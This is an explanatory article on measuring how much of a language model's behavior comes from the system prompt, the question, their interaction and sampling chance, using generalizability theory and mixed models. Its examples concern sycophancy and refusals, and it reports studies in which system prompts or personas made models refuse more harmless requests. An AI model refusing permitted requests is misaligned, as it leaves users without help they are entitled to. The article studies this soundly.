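# How much of a language model's behavior comes from the system prompt, the question and chance

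## What are the parts being compared, and why compare them?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies build chat assistants, coding tools and customer-service agents on such models. A single model's behavior varies a good deal. It may refuse a request in one test and comply in the next, or praise a weak business plan for one user and criticize the same plan for another. This matters to safety researchers because they test a model in a limited number of situations and then have to draw conclusions about all the others.

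Some of the variation in a language model's answers comes from the system prompt, the instructions that a company places before the conversation, and some comes from the user's question. Some comes from the combination of the two, as when an instruction changes the answers to one question but not to another. The rest is chance, since a model can give different answers to the same input. Psychologists developed the statistics for dividing up variation in this way decades ago, for test scores, and researchers now apply them to language models.

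### What goes into an answer

The text that reaches a chat model usually has two parts. The operator, meaning the company or developer running the product, writes a system prompt, which comes before the conversation and which users often never see. The user then types a message. In an example from Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, the developer guide for the Claude models, the system prompt describes the model as a coding assistant specializing in Python, and the user asks how to sort a list of dictionaries. That system prompt gives the model a persona, a character to answer as. Other system prompts contain only rules or background facts.

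OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes an order of authority among instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Developers cannot override some rules, such as those against contributing to catastrophic risks. Other rules are defaults that a developer or user can change, including the rule against sycophancy (telling users what they would like to hear). Under this scheme, a system prompt should change how sycophantic a model is more easily than it changes how often the model gives the most dangerous kinds of help. But OpenAI presents the scheme partly as a target, so how closely real models follow it needs to be measured.

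Chance enters when the model writes its reply. The model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For Claude, a token is roughly 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats with the longer text. An early draw can affect much of what follows. For example, a reply that opens with "Sure" will probably continue differently from one that opens with "Sorry".

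The temperature setting controls how random the draws are. The software divides the model's raw scores for the tokens by the temperature before turning them into probabilities (Pozo Ramos, *temperature*). Suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 75% and 25% at temperature 1. At 0.5 they become 90% and 10%, and at 2 they become about 63% and 37%. Near zero, the software almost always picks the more likely token.

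Many studies set the temperature to zero to get rid of chance, but this does not fully work. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, points out that a model almost evenly split between two answers will give the same one every time at zero, so the setting hides the split without removing it. He also cites work in which the computing infrastructure alone made accuracy vary at temperature zero, with a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points. The option is also disappearing. Anthropic documents that setting the temperature on Claude Sonnet 5 returns an error. For such models, the only way to see the chance part is to send the same input several times and compare the answers, which are called repeats.

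### From an answer to a score

To analyze answers statistically, researchers first have to turn text into numbers. They usually use a judge, which is a person or (more often now) another language model that reads each answer and labels it. For harm, the label may simply be harmful or not harmful, and a model's score is the percentage of its answers labeled harmful. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) used six labels, partly because simpler schemes often count a clarifying question as a refusal. The judge was shown only the answer, so the system prompt could not influence its label. It labeled each answer three times under differently worded instructions, and unresolved disagreements went to a panel of judges.

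Sycophancy is harder to score, because a model may agree with a user who is right. One solution is to test whether the model's answer changes with what it is told about the user. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) had models comment on a news event, first without any information about the user and then after being told the user's political identity, opinion or both. They had three judge models place every comment on a scale from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right), and measured sycophancy as the shift between the two comments.

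Judges also add variation. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested twelve versions of the instructions to a single judge model, and the share of DeepSeek V3's responses judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Across the models tested, rephrasing alone caused most of the variation. A comparison of system prompts and questions therefore has to keep the judge and its instructions fixed or count them as another source of variation.

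### A two-by-two example

Variance measures how spread out scores are. It is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, so it is zero when all the scores are equal. Because the distances are squared, the variances due to separate sources add up to the total in a balanced design, and each source's contribution can be given as a percentage, called its variance share.

Suppose a tester has two system prompts, one for a plain assistant and one for a warm companion who keeps the user's spirits up. The tester also has two questions. In one, the user shares a clumsy poem and asks whether it is ready for a magazine. In the other, the user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia and asks for confirmation. The tester sends each combination of system prompt and question ten times, and a judge marks which answers are sycophantic.

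| System prompt | Poem | Capital | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain assistant | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 25% |
| Warm companion | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 55% |
| Average | 65% | 15% | 40% |

This is a crossed design, since every system prompt meets every question. Each combination, with its ten repeats, is a cell.

The system-prompt part is the gap between the row averages, 25% and 55%, and the question part is the gap between the column averages, 65% and 15%. The pairing part, which statisticians call the interaction, is the difference between a cell's actual rate and the rate expected from adding the two separate effects. The companion prompt is 15 points above the overall average of 40%, and the poem is 25 points above it, so the expected rate for the companion-and-poem cell is 80%. The actual rate is 90%. Put another way, the companion prompt raised sycophancy by 50 points on the poem but only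 10 on the capital. Sampling is the variation inside a cell. For example, the plain assistant got the same poem ten times and flattered the poet in four of its answers.

If a sycophantic answer is scored as 1 and any other answer as 0, the total variance is 0.24. The system prompt accounts for 9.4% of that variance, the question for 26.0%, the interaction between them for 4.2%, and chance in sampling for 60.4%. Chance is the largest part, even though the table looks orderly, because these percentages describe single answers. Averaging ten repeats cuts the sampling variance to a tenth.

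Averaging ten answers per cell does not remove all chance variation. A cell with a true rate of 40% will show three, four or five sycophantic answers out of ten only about two times in three. The interaction in the table shifts each cell's count by one answer, so it could easily be due to chance, and the formulas of generalizability theory are partly meant to subtract such chance effects. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems from Stanford AIMS Lab, explains that with a single answer per cell, a real interaction could not be distinguished from chance, because each cell would hold only one 0 or one 1.

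### Whose persona, and which question?

*Greener Than Humans?* (2026), a study of environmental attitudes, distinguishes two kinds of persona. The prompt "You are a CFO" assigns a model persona, and a model that then answers like a CFO is following instructions. "I am a CFO" describes a user persona, the identity of the person asking. If the model then shifts its answers toward what a CFO would like to hear, it is being sycophantic.

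A system prompt can describe the user as well as the character the model plays. Fu and colleagues put the description of the user there, and so does *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), which compares the setup to an assistant that loads a stored user profile before the first message. A reported "system prompt effect" on sycophancy could therefore come from either description, and the two may have different effects. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, giving the model a political persona changed its starting position but had limited effect on how far the user's identity or opinion then shifted that position.

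A new question also differs from a new wording of an old one. "How do I get rid of a wasp nest?" and "What is the best way to remove a wasp nest?" are two wordings of one question, while "How do I get rid of mice?" is a different question. We expect a model to treat different questions differently, but when its verdict changes between two wordings of the same question, that usually points to something unstable in the model or the test. *Brittlebench* (2026) has separate terms for the question, the altered wording and the run. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures the effects of run and wording separately for each question, using ten random seeds under one wording for the first and thirty prompt variants at temperature zero for the second.

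The effects of wording are easy to overestimate when each prompt is run only once. *LLMbench* (2026), a tool for comparing model outputs, includes an example in which adding a period to a prompt produced an answer with only 33% word overlap with the original. That figure means little without knowing how much two answers to the unaltered prompt overlap.

A study's result can depend on whether a changed prompt counts as a new wording or a new task. Messing counts two prompts as rewordings of each other only if the task, inserted content, answer format, reasoning level and scoring method all stay the same. In his analysis of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, one of five prompts left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many answers ran on until they hit the length limit. Wording explained 2.7% of the uncertainty in the average score after he excluded that prompt, but would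 have explained 70% if he had kept it and marked the cut-off answers wrong.

The same instruction in a system prompt can also be worded in different ways. Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote three variants of every instruction they tested, so that an instruction's effect would not depend on one wording that happened to work well.

### Why the split matters

Each part calls for a different remedy, and money spent on the wrong one is largely wasted.

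If the system-prompt part is large, a test under one system prompt is a poor guide to how the model behaves in products that use others, and adding questions will not help. Messing shows a similar problem with data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of model answers. He scored the pairs with one judge and one wording of the instructions, then computed 95% confidence intervals, which should contain the true value 95% of the time. With 2,000 pairs, they contained it only 78% of the time, because more data had narrowed the intervals around the result for that judge and wording. His example concerns judges and their instructions, but the same arithmetic applies to a test that uses a single system prompt.

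Results sometimes hold when the system prompt changes. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of how models misuse stored memories, repeated part of its evaluation with system prompts in the style of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and found no systematic difference. But all three are general-purpose assistant prompts, and the check used only 50 samples. Assigning a persona can change a model's behavior. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), models with a persona at first complied with more harmful requests than the same models without one, and also refused more harmless ones.

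When much of the uncertainty comes from differences among questions, an evaluation needs more questions. On MMLU, these differences made up about 80% of it, and Messing found that asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the same budget mainly for new questions.

When chance accounts for much of the variation in a model's answers, it is worth asking each question more than once. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) estimates that judging a model by one answer per request misclassifies 7.6% of requests, and recommends at least three answers. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller, Hanel and colleagues, 2026) attributes 10–34% of the variance to repeated sampling from the same model, and warns that studies with single answers can mistake this variance for an effect of the prompt.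 The hardest result to deal with is a large interaction, meaning that the system prompt's effect depends heavily on the question. An average over questions then won't predict what a given system prompt does to a given question, so the tester has to try the combinations that matter.

### What a share cannot tell

A variance share depends on the system prompts and questions tested, as well as on the model. If a second plain assistant replaced the warm companion in the table, the system-prompt share would probably drop to almost nothing, even though the model was the same. The choice of questions matters just as much. *p1* (2026), a study of automatic prompt improvement, drew 128 answers for each system prompt. The differences between system prompts were clear on a set of instruction-following tasks, but random variation from sampling obscured them on competition mathematics problems.

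The same data can give different results under different statistical methods. *SHARP* (2026), which measures social harms in model answers, attributes 25.8% of the variance to the question under one standard method and about zero under another.

Knowing that the system prompt accounts for a large share of the variation doesn't explain how it changes behavior. When a system prompt raises refusals of dangerous requests, the model may have become better at telling dangerous requests from safe ones, or it may refuse more of everything. Gupta and Tanwisuth separated these possibilities by including safe requests and counting the wrongful refusals. Across 13 models, the type of system prompt explained 28.6% of the variation in willingness to refuse that the other factors in their analysis did not explain. The corresponding figure for the ability to tell safe requests from dangerous ones was 8.0%,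 so the prompts mostly changed how readily the models refused. The finding rests mainly on ten open-weight models, which received 850 requests each. The three proprietary models, including GPT-6 Astra, received only 28 to 30 each.

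## How does generalizability theory split the variance?

The shares for the poem and the capital describe only two system prompts and two questions. A tester usually wants to know how much system prompts and questions matter in general, including the ones nobody tried. Generalizability theory is a way to estimate this. Its original setting was school tests, where a student's mark depends on the student, the essay topic and the grader.

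### From one error term to several

Classical test theory treats a score as a true score plus an error. The error term combines everything that could make a second test come out differently, without separating the causes. Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam replaced this single error term with several, one for each source they could identify. They did most of this research in the 1960s, according to Brennan and Liao's *G Theory References* (2022), and set it out in a 1972 book, *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*.

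Cronbach and colleagues start from how people use scores. In the central passage, quoted in Shavelson and Webb's review *Generalizability Theory* (1981), they argue that someone making a decision hardly ever cares about the answer to one particular question, put by one tester at one moment, because other questions and testers would have served as well. The ideal figure would be the person's average over all acceptable questions, testers and moments, which they call the universe score. Reliability then becomes "a question of accuracy of generalization".

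Splitting the error changes predictions of a test's reliability. Brennan's teaching module *Generalizability Theory* (1992) uses an imaginary writing test in which each student writes on three topics and two raters grade every essay. The test's reliability is 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. The classical formula gives 0.85 if the number of topics is doubled. Generalizability theory gives 0.82, because some of the error comes from raters who are harsher on some students than on others, and extra topics don't reduce that error.

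Cronbach and colleagues called their book "complexly organized and by no means simple to follow". Brennan quotes this remark in *Generalizability Theory* (2001) to explain why the field needed a new book. By then, statisticians had also found better ways to estimate variance components.

### The model and its assumptions

A facet is a set of similar conditions of measurement, such as questions, system prompts or judges. The investigator decides which conditions belong to the facet, and together they make up its universe. One tester's universe of system prompts might be short customer-service instructions, and another's fictional characters for role-play. Brennan stresses in his module that neither choice is wrong, but results for one universe may be of little use to someone interested in the other.

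For a single language model tested under several system prompts, each score is a sum of five terms:

score = mean + system prompt + question + interaction + sampling

These are the parts from the two-by-two example, except that the averages now cover the whole universe. The system-prompt term is how far one system prompt's average over every question in the universe, including those nobody asked, is from the overall mean. The sampling term is how far one answer's score is from its cell's true average, meaning the average over unlimited repeats.

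Every term except the mean has a variance. Writing s for system prompt, q for question and e for sampling, the four variance components add up to the variance of single answers:

total variance = σ²(s) + σ²(q) + σ²(sq) + σ²(e)

This addition requires the effects to be uncorrelated. Stanford AIMS Lab derives that from the definitions of the terms, provided the tester samples system prompts and questions independently of each other. The effects don't have to follow a bell curve. Repeats must also be independent, so each one needs a fresh conversation. The model has only one sampling variance, σ²(e), which is the average over cells when some are noisier than others. With yes-or-no scores, the noise will differ between cells because it depends on each cell's rate of yes scores.

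### Expected mean squares

Nobody can observe the variance components directly, because the spread among the averages in a table always mixes real differences with sampling noise. The method therefore estimates how much of the spread to expect from noise and subtracts it.

Suppose a crossed design has *a* system prompts, *b* questions and *n* repeats in every cell. Equal numbers in all cells make the design balanced. The average for one system prompt covers *bn* answers. It contains the overall mean, that system prompt's effect, the average of *b* question effects, the average of *b* interaction effects and the average of *bn* sampling deviations. Every system prompt meets the same questions, so the average question effect is the same for all of them and drops out of any comparison between them. The remaining parts do differ. Averaging *b* independent terms divides their variance by *b*,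 so the expected variance among the system-prompt averages is:

σ²(s) + σ²(sq)/*b* + σ²(e)/*bn*

The mean square for system prompts is the observed variance of the system prompts' averages, multiplied by *bn* to put it on the scale of single answers. If system prompts and questions made no difference, every mean square would be about equal to σ²(e).

The derivation for questions is the same, with *a* in place of *b*. For the interaction, the analyst takes each cell's average and removes the effects of its system prompt and its question. The remainder contains the interaction and the average of *n* sampling deviations, so its variance is σ²(sq) + σ²(e)/*n*, and the mean square is *n* times that. The within-cell mean square is the variance among repeats, averaged over the cells.

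| Source | Degrees of freedom | Expected mean square |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | *a* − 1 | σ²(e) + *n*σ²(sq) + *bn*σ²(s) |
| Question | *b* − 1 | σ²(e) + *n*σ²(sq) + *an*σ²(q) |
| Interaction | (*a* − 1)(*b* − 1) | σ²(e) + *n*σ²(sq) |
| Within cells | *ab*(*n* − 1) | σ²(e) |

The degrees of freedom for a mean square are the number of independent comparisons that go into it. Four system prompts, for example, give only three, because the fourth prompt's average can be calculated from the other three and the overall mean.

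The table gives four equations with four unknowns. The analyst replaces the expected mean squares with the observed ones and solves from the bottom row upward.

### An example with 200 answers

Suppose a tester runs each of 4 system prompts with each of 10 questions 5 times, and a judge grades each of the 200 answers for sycophancy from 0 to 10. The mean squares are 28.5 for system prompts, 23.5 for questions, 3.5 for their interaction and 1.0 within cells.

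| Source | Calculation | Component | Share | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | (28.5 − 3.5) / 50 | 0.5 | 17% | 0.47 |
| Question | (23.5 − 3.5) / 20 | 1.0 | 33% | 0.56 |
| Interaction | (3.5 − 1.0) / 5 | 0.5 | 17% | 0.19 |
| Sampling | 1.0 | 1.0 | 33% | 0.11 |

The system prompt has the largest mean square but ties for the smallest variance component. Its mean square is large mainly because each system-prompt average includes 50 answers, compared with 20 for each question average. Comparing mean squares across rows therefore does not show which source of variance matters more.

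The standard errors are large. They come from a general formula in Shavelson and Webb, which works best when the effects follow a bell curve. The system-prompt component is 0.5 with a standard error of 0.47, so its true value could be close to zero or twice as large. This is the least certain estimate in the table because the system prompt has only 3 degrees of freedom, compared with 160 for sampling, and it is probably the one the tester cares about most. Even unlimited repeats would only reduce its standard error to about 0.45. Shavelson and Webb describe simulations by Smith in which stable estimates for a facet needed at least eight conditions of it.

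With two conditions per facet, the estimates are barely usable. The same formulas applied to the poem and the capital give 8% for the system prompt, 33% for the question, 8% for the interaction and 51% for sampling. The simple calculation gave 9%, 26%, 4% and 60%. The estimated interaction share rose, even though the formulas subtract noise, because they also correct for two sampled conditions usually understating the spread in a whole population. If there were no interaction, an estimate that large would still occur by chance about one time in eight.

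Subtraction can also produce a negative estimate, even though a variance can't be negative. If the mean square for system prompts had been 2.5, the estimate would have been (2.5 − 3.5) / 50, or −0.02. This happens easily when the true component is small. If the true component is zero, the mean squares for system prompts and for the interaction have the same expected value, and in a design of this size the first will be smaller than the second more than half the time.

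A negative estimate sometimes indicates that the statistical model does not fit the data. For example, if a tester asks for five different answers in one conversation, the language model may make each answer differ from the earlier ones. The repeats are then not independent, and the variance within cells may exceed the interaction mean square, which makes the estimated interaction variance negative.

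Analysts usually follow Cronbach and colleagues' suggestion to replace a negative estimate with zero and use that zero in the remaining calculations. If the interaction estimate is negative, for example, they set it to zero and then subtract the within-cell mean square, rather than the interaction mean square, from the system-prompt mean square. Shavelson and Webb point out that this biases the estimates. Because it removes only the errors below zero, estimates of a component that is truly zero will average slightly above zero over many studies. Shavelson and Webb favor Bayesian methods, which rule out negative values. *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, a course from the National Council on Measurement in Education, adds that the standard estimation methods usually agree closely except when negative estimates occur.

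### What one repeat, one system prompt or separate questions conceal

If a tester collects only one answer per cell, the interaction can't be separated from chance. The within-cell row disappears, and the interaction mean square has an expected value of σ²(sq) + σ²(e), which is 1.5 in the example. An interaction variance of 0.5 and a sampling variance of 1.0 would give that total, but so would an interaction variance of 1.5 and no sampling variance. The tester can still estimate the components for the system prompt and the question, because this only requires subtracting the combined figure from their mean squares. However, half of the total variance couldn't be divided between interaction and chance.

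Treating single answers as the true rates of their cells exaggerates the interaction. When Stanford AIMS Lab did this in a simulation, the estimated interaction was far too large and approached the correct value only as the number of repeats grew.

Large studies can also leave noise mixed with an interaction. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 language models rate transcripts of school mathematics lessons on seven aspects of teaching, using several prompting strategies. They measured the squared gap between each rating and how much the teacher's students actually learned, then split the variance of that gap with a crossed random-effects model. The choice of model and prompting strategy reliably accounted for only 15% of it. Their design separates the effects of model, strategy, transcript and aspect of teaching, along with most of the interactions. But the residual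 term combines the four-way interaction with noise, so the analysis does not measure how much would change if the same ratings were run again.

When a study uses only one system prompt, the system prompt component disappears from the analysis and the interaction merges with the question component, because the questions then differ both in their general tendency and in how that prompt affects the answers to them. NCME's course calls this "the problem of one", after a paper by Brennan. In the example, the question's share would be 1.5 out of 2.5, or 60%, instead of 33%. A study of one question under many system prompts has the opposite bias, and the system prompt's share would be 50% instead of 17%.

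Nesting is a less obvious version of the same problem. Questions are nested within system prompts when each system prompt has its own set. If the tester had drawn ten different questions for each of the four system prompts, the question effect and the interaction would merge into one component of 1.5. A system prompt could also look more sycophantic than the others just because its questions happened to invite flattery. In a crossed design, every system prompt gets the same questions, so this effect cancels when the system prompts are compared.

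The problem is worse if the sets of questions come from different populations. A tester might give a doctor persona only medical questions and a lawyer persona only legal ones. Any difference between their answers could then come from the persona or from the subject, and adding more questions of the same kind would not show which.

Wordings are always nested within questions, because a wording of one question cannot also be a wording of another. Brennan advises crossing whatever can be crossed in the study that estimates the components. An analyst can then work out how a nested test would perform by adding the components that nesting would merge, but cannot separate components that are already merged in nested data.

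### The object of measurement

The split treats all four components alike, but to say how reliable a test is, the tester must choose what it is supposed to measure, called the object of measurement. Differences among the members of that object are the signal. In education, the object is nearly always the student. Cardinet, Tourneur and Allal pointed out in the 1970s that the mathematics works equally well for any other choice, a principle they called symmetry.

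A company choosing between system prompts would treat the prompts as the object of measurement. Each prompt's universe score is its average over all questions in the universe and all possible repeats. The variance among these scores is σ²(s), or 0.5. The question, the interaction between prompt and question, and sampling become possible sources of error.

How much error they cause depends on the decision. If the company only wants to rank its system prompts, the questions' general tendencies do no harm, because all four faced the same ten. The interaction still does, since ten other questions might favor a different system prompt, and so does sampling. Averaging over 10 questions and 50 answers gives:

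relative error variance = 0.5/10 + 1.0/50 = 0.07

relative coefficient = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.07) = 0.88

The relative coefficient, which the literature calls the generalizability coefficient, is the signal divided by the sum of signal and error. A value of 0.88 means that if the tester scored many such system prompts on two separate sets of ten questions, the two sets of scores would correlate at about 0.88.

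Now suppose the company has a rule that no system prompt may average above 5 on the sycophancy scale. The level of the score then matters, and an unusually provocative set of questions would push every system prompt toward the limit. The question component counts as error as well:

absolute error variance = 1.0/10 + 0.5/10 + 1.0/50 = 0.17

absolute coefficient = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.17) = 0.75

This second coefficient is also called the index of dependability. The square root of 0.17 is 0.41. About two times in three, a system prompt's score on the test will fall within 0.41 points of its universe score, so a system prompt that averages 4.8 has not clearly met the rule.

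If each system prompt had its own ten questions, even the ranking would depend partly on which questions each prompt happened to get, and the relative coefficient would drop to 0.75 too.

The coefficient can be 0.88 even though the system prompt's share of the variance is only 17%, because the coefficient describes averages over 50 answers, while the share describes single answers. With enough data, even a facet with a small share can be easy to measure, so a high coefficient does not show that the system prompt matters much for any one reply.

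The same data can also be used to compare questions, for example to find the ones most likely to draw out flattery. Questions are then the object of measurement, and system prompts become a source of error. Each question's average covers four system prompts and 20 answers. The relative coefficient is 0.85 and the absolute coefficient is 0.77.

An interaction with the object of measurement can account for as much variance as the object itself. Shavelson and Webb report a 1978 study in which two interviewers separately questioned 20 survivors of a disaster, and two raters scored the interviews for anxiety. The variance component was 1.84 for survivors and 1.82 for the interaction between survivor and interviewer, so how anxious a survivor seemed depended heavily on who interviewed them. With two interviewers and two raters, the coefficient was 0.56.

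### Fixed or random

These calculations all treat the ten questions as a sample from a wider universe, which makes questions a random facet. A facet is fixed when only the tested conditions matter. For example, a company with three products, each with its own system prompt, may care only about those three prompts, in which case system prompts are a fixed facet.

The choice changes the results even though the data stay the same. In the example, suppose that the tester cares only about these ten questions and would use the same ones in any future test. How each system prompt's effect varies across these questions is then part of what the tester wants to measure. The interaction, averaged over ten questions, therefore counts as signal instead of error, which raises the signal to 0.55. Only sampling remains as error, at 0.02, and the coefficient rises from 0.88 to 0.96. In Brennan's module, fixing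 the essay topics raises the coefficient from 0.74 to 0.88, but according to the module, the investigator can then no longer infer anything about other topics.

Researchers almost never draw questions at random, but a facet can still count as random rather than fixed if the tester would have been equally content with other conditions in place of those used. Shavelson and Webb base this standard on exchangeability, an idea from the statistician Bruno de Finetti. They use it to answer the psychologist Jane Loevinger, who argued in 1965 that experts select test items and nobody has a catalog of all possible items to sample from. By this standard, fifty everyday requests for advice are probably a random facet. Fifty jailbreaks, chosen because each had already worked on some model, could represent other successful jailbreaks but not harmful requests in general.

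The standard treatment of a fixed facet is to average over its conditions, which can hide differences between them. Shavelson and Webb discuss a study that averaged teachers' behavior over reading and mathematics lessons, although teachers behave quite differently in the two. They suggest reporting each condition separately as well as the average. A study of refusals should likewise report results for harmful and harmless requests separately, as well as the average.

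The opposite error, treating a sample as if it were the whole population, has a long history in research on language. Psychologists would compare two classes of words by testing a few dozen examples on a group of people. Their statistics allowed for the possibility that other people might respond differently, but not that other words might give different results. Clark named this mistake in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1973). On his research page, *Common ground, grounding, and collaboration*, he describes the resulting claims as "not just false but often wildly exaggerated".

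Suppose that in the 200-answer example system prompts make no difference on average, so σ²(s) is zero, and the other components are unchanged. An analyst who ignores the sampling of questions will compare the system-prompt mean square, which has an expected value of 3.5 because it includes the interaction, with the within-cell mean square, which has an expected value of 1.0. A test with an intended false-alarm rate of 5% will then have an actual rate of about 50%. The differences it detects are real for those ten questions but would not carry over to another ten. Comparing the system-prompt mean square with the interaction mean square brings the rate back to 5%. In simulations of psychology experiments, Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, found that false alarms could reach at least ten times the intended rate in extreme cases.

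Clark's remedy was a test statistic that allows for variation among both people and words. According to seminar slides by Schuurman (2011), Raaijmakers and colleagues objected that careful experimenters match their words across conditions or rotate them, which removes most of the bias. Here, giving every system prompt the same questions is the closest possible match, and it cancels the question effect. But it doesn't remove the interaction, which caused all of the false alarms in the example.

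Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, offered a more general solution. Social psychologists often show participants photographs of, say, Black and white faces and draw conclusions about reactions to the two groups. Judd and colleagues think researchers neglected the variation among photographs partly because older methods were awkward to use when both people and photographs are samples. They proposed mixed models with crossed random factors, which estimate the variance among people and among photographs at once, and showed that analyses that omit either factor can be substantially biased. The crossed random-effects model for system prompts and questions has the same structure.

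### Fitting the model with software

Analysts today rarely compute mean squares by hand. In lme4, a widely used package for the statistical language R, the formula for the model is:

`score ~ 1 + (1 | system_prompt) + (1 | question) + (1 | system_prompt:question)`

The first 1 is the mean. Each term in parentheses is a random effect with its own variance component, and the package reports the sampling variance as the residual. With one answer per cell, the last term must be removed, and the residual then contains both the interaction and sampling variance. If the system prompts are fixed, as for the company with three products, `system_prompt` replaces the first term in parentheses, and the output contains an estimated average for each system prompt instead of a variance component.

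By default, lme4 estimates variance components by restricted maximum likelihood. It finds the values that make the observed data most probable, after setting aside the part of the data needed to estimate the mean and any other fixed effects. Ordinary maximum likelihood omits this adjustment and tends to make the estimates too small, much as dividing by the number of observations, instead of one less, makes a sample variance too small.

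On the balanced example, lme4 would return the same 0.5, 1.0, 0.5 and 1.0 as the mean squares. The results differ when the mean squares would give a negative component, because lme4 doesn't estimate components below zero, and when some cells have fewer answers than others. Missing answers are common, for instance when a reply is cut off or a judge returns no usable grade. When cells have unequal numbers of answers, the sums of squares no longer add up neatly and the simple table of expected mean squares doesn't apply, but the lme4 formula stays the same.

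A variance component that the software estimates as exactly zero may still be positive, particularly with few system prompts. Stanford AIMS Lab warns that the standard likelihood-ratio test for a zero variance assumes the true value could lie on either side of zero, but a variance cannot be negative. The usual reference table therefore makes the evidence for an interaction look weaker than it is.

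## What changes when the behavior is rare or yes-or-no?

The linear crossed model suits a sycophancy score from 0 to 10. Refusals and harmful answers usually get a yes-or-no label, and a well-trained model may give a harmful answer only once in thousands of attempts. The variance of such a label depends on how common the behavior is, and the same data can give very different variance shares depending on the scale the analyst uses.

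### The variance of a 0 or a 1

Suppose a judge scores each misbehaving answer as 1 and every other answer as 0. Let *p* be a cell's true rate of misbehavior over unlimited repeats, and let *m* be the average of *p* over all cells. The variance of single answers is *m*(1 − *m*), and the law of total variance splits it into two parts:

*m*(1 − *m*) = average of *p*(1 − *p*) + variance of *p*

The first part is the sampling variance. A cell contributes most to it when the model misbehaves 50% of the time, and nothing when the model always or never misbehaves. The second part is the variance between cells, which contains the system-prompt, question and interaction components. For the poem and the capital, *p*(1 − *p*) averages 0.145 over the four cells, so chance accounts for 60.4% of the total variance of 0.24.

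Suppose two language models both misbehave in 2% of answers. Model A misbehaves 2% of the time in every cell, while model B always misbehaves in 2% of cells and never in the rest. Both have a total variance of 0.0196, but it comes entirely from sampling in model A and entirely from differences between cells in model B.

| Chance of seeing at least one misbehaving answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
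| 100 different cells, one answer each | 87% | 87% |
| 10 different cells, ten answers each | 87% | 18% |
| One cell, 50 answers | 64% | 2% |

A test needs at least two answers per cell to distinguish model A from model B, because the share of variance between cells equals the correlation between two answers from the same cell. That correlation is 0 for model A and 1 for model B.

A company deploying model A can't fix the problem by blocking certain questions, since no question is worse than any other. It could check each answer and draw a new one when the check fails, and the new answer would be fine 98% of the time. But a malicious user can also keep trying, and will probably succeed within 35 attempts. With model B, trying again helps neither the company nor the user. The company can eliminate the problem by finding and fixing the bad combinations of system prompt and question, but until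 it does, some users get a bad answer every time.

Most real models are somewhere in between, and for rare behaviors the sampling share is often close to 100%. If no cell has a rate above 10%, sampling accounts for at least 90% of the variance. The cells can still differ a lot. If half the cells never misbehave and the other half do so 4% of the time, the cells account for only 2% of the variance, although all of the misbehavior comes from the second half.

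### Shares on the log-odds scale

Adding effects to probabilities causes trouble near 0 and 1. A system prompt that adds 15 points to most cells can't add 15 points to a cell already at 95%. Logistic mixed models avoid this by adding the effects on the scale of log-odds, where the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*):

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = mean + system prompt + question + interaction

The effects are random, and each has its own variance, as in the linear model. The equation has no sampling term because *p* already determines how much the repeats vary.

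To compute variance shares on this scale, analysts need a sampling variance to go with the others, and they take it from an imaginary variable. Suppose that every answer has a hidden tendency, equal to its cell's log-odds plus random noise, and that the answer misbehaves whenever the tendency is above zero. If the noise follows the standard logistic distribution, this reproduces every cell's rate exactly. The variance of that distribution is π²/3, or about 3.29. The share between cells on this hidden scale, called the latent scale, is therefore:

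latent share = variance of log-odds / (variance of log-odds + 3.29)

*A simulation study for evaluating the performance of clustering measures* (Adam, Twabi and Manda, 2021) reports that a log-odds variance of 0.2 gives a share of 5.7%, a variance of 1.0 gives 23%, and a variance of 1.5 gives 31%.

The figure of 3.29 is fixed by convention, but the actual sampling variance changes with how rare the behavior is. In each row below, half the cells have the lower rate of misbehavior and half have the higher rate, with the odds of misbehavior about seven times as high at the higher rate.

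| Rates in the two halves | Average | Cell share, probability scale | Cell share, latent scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% and 3.5% | 2% | 1.1% | 23% |
| 27% and 73% | 50% | 21% | 23% |

The two scales give nearly the same share for the common behavior, but for the rare one, the share on the latent scale is twenty times as large as on the other scale. Both figures correctly describe the same data.

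*The coefficient of determination R2 and intra-class correlation coefficient* (Nakagawa, Johnson and Schielzeth, 2017) explains the gap by showing that replacing 3.29 with 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) roughly recovers the share on the probability scale. This quantity has a minimum of 4, at a rate of 50%, and rises to 51 at 2%, so the latent share is always higher. In the paper's example, on the color of simulated beetles, the latent share is 22.6% and the share on the probability scale is 19.5%. The gap is small because the two colors were about equally common.

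De Villemereuil, Schielzeth and colleagues (2016) argue in *General Methods for Evolutionary Quantitative Genetic Inference from Generalized Mixed Models* that the right scale for the heritability of a trait depends on what one wants to know. The same applies here. The probability scale shows how much knowing the system prompt and question helps someone predict a single answer, and it is the right scale for planning how many repeats to run. The latent scale is better for asking whether system prompts shift a model's tendencies as strongly for a rare behavior as for a common one. A share is hard to compare with other shares unless its scale is reported.

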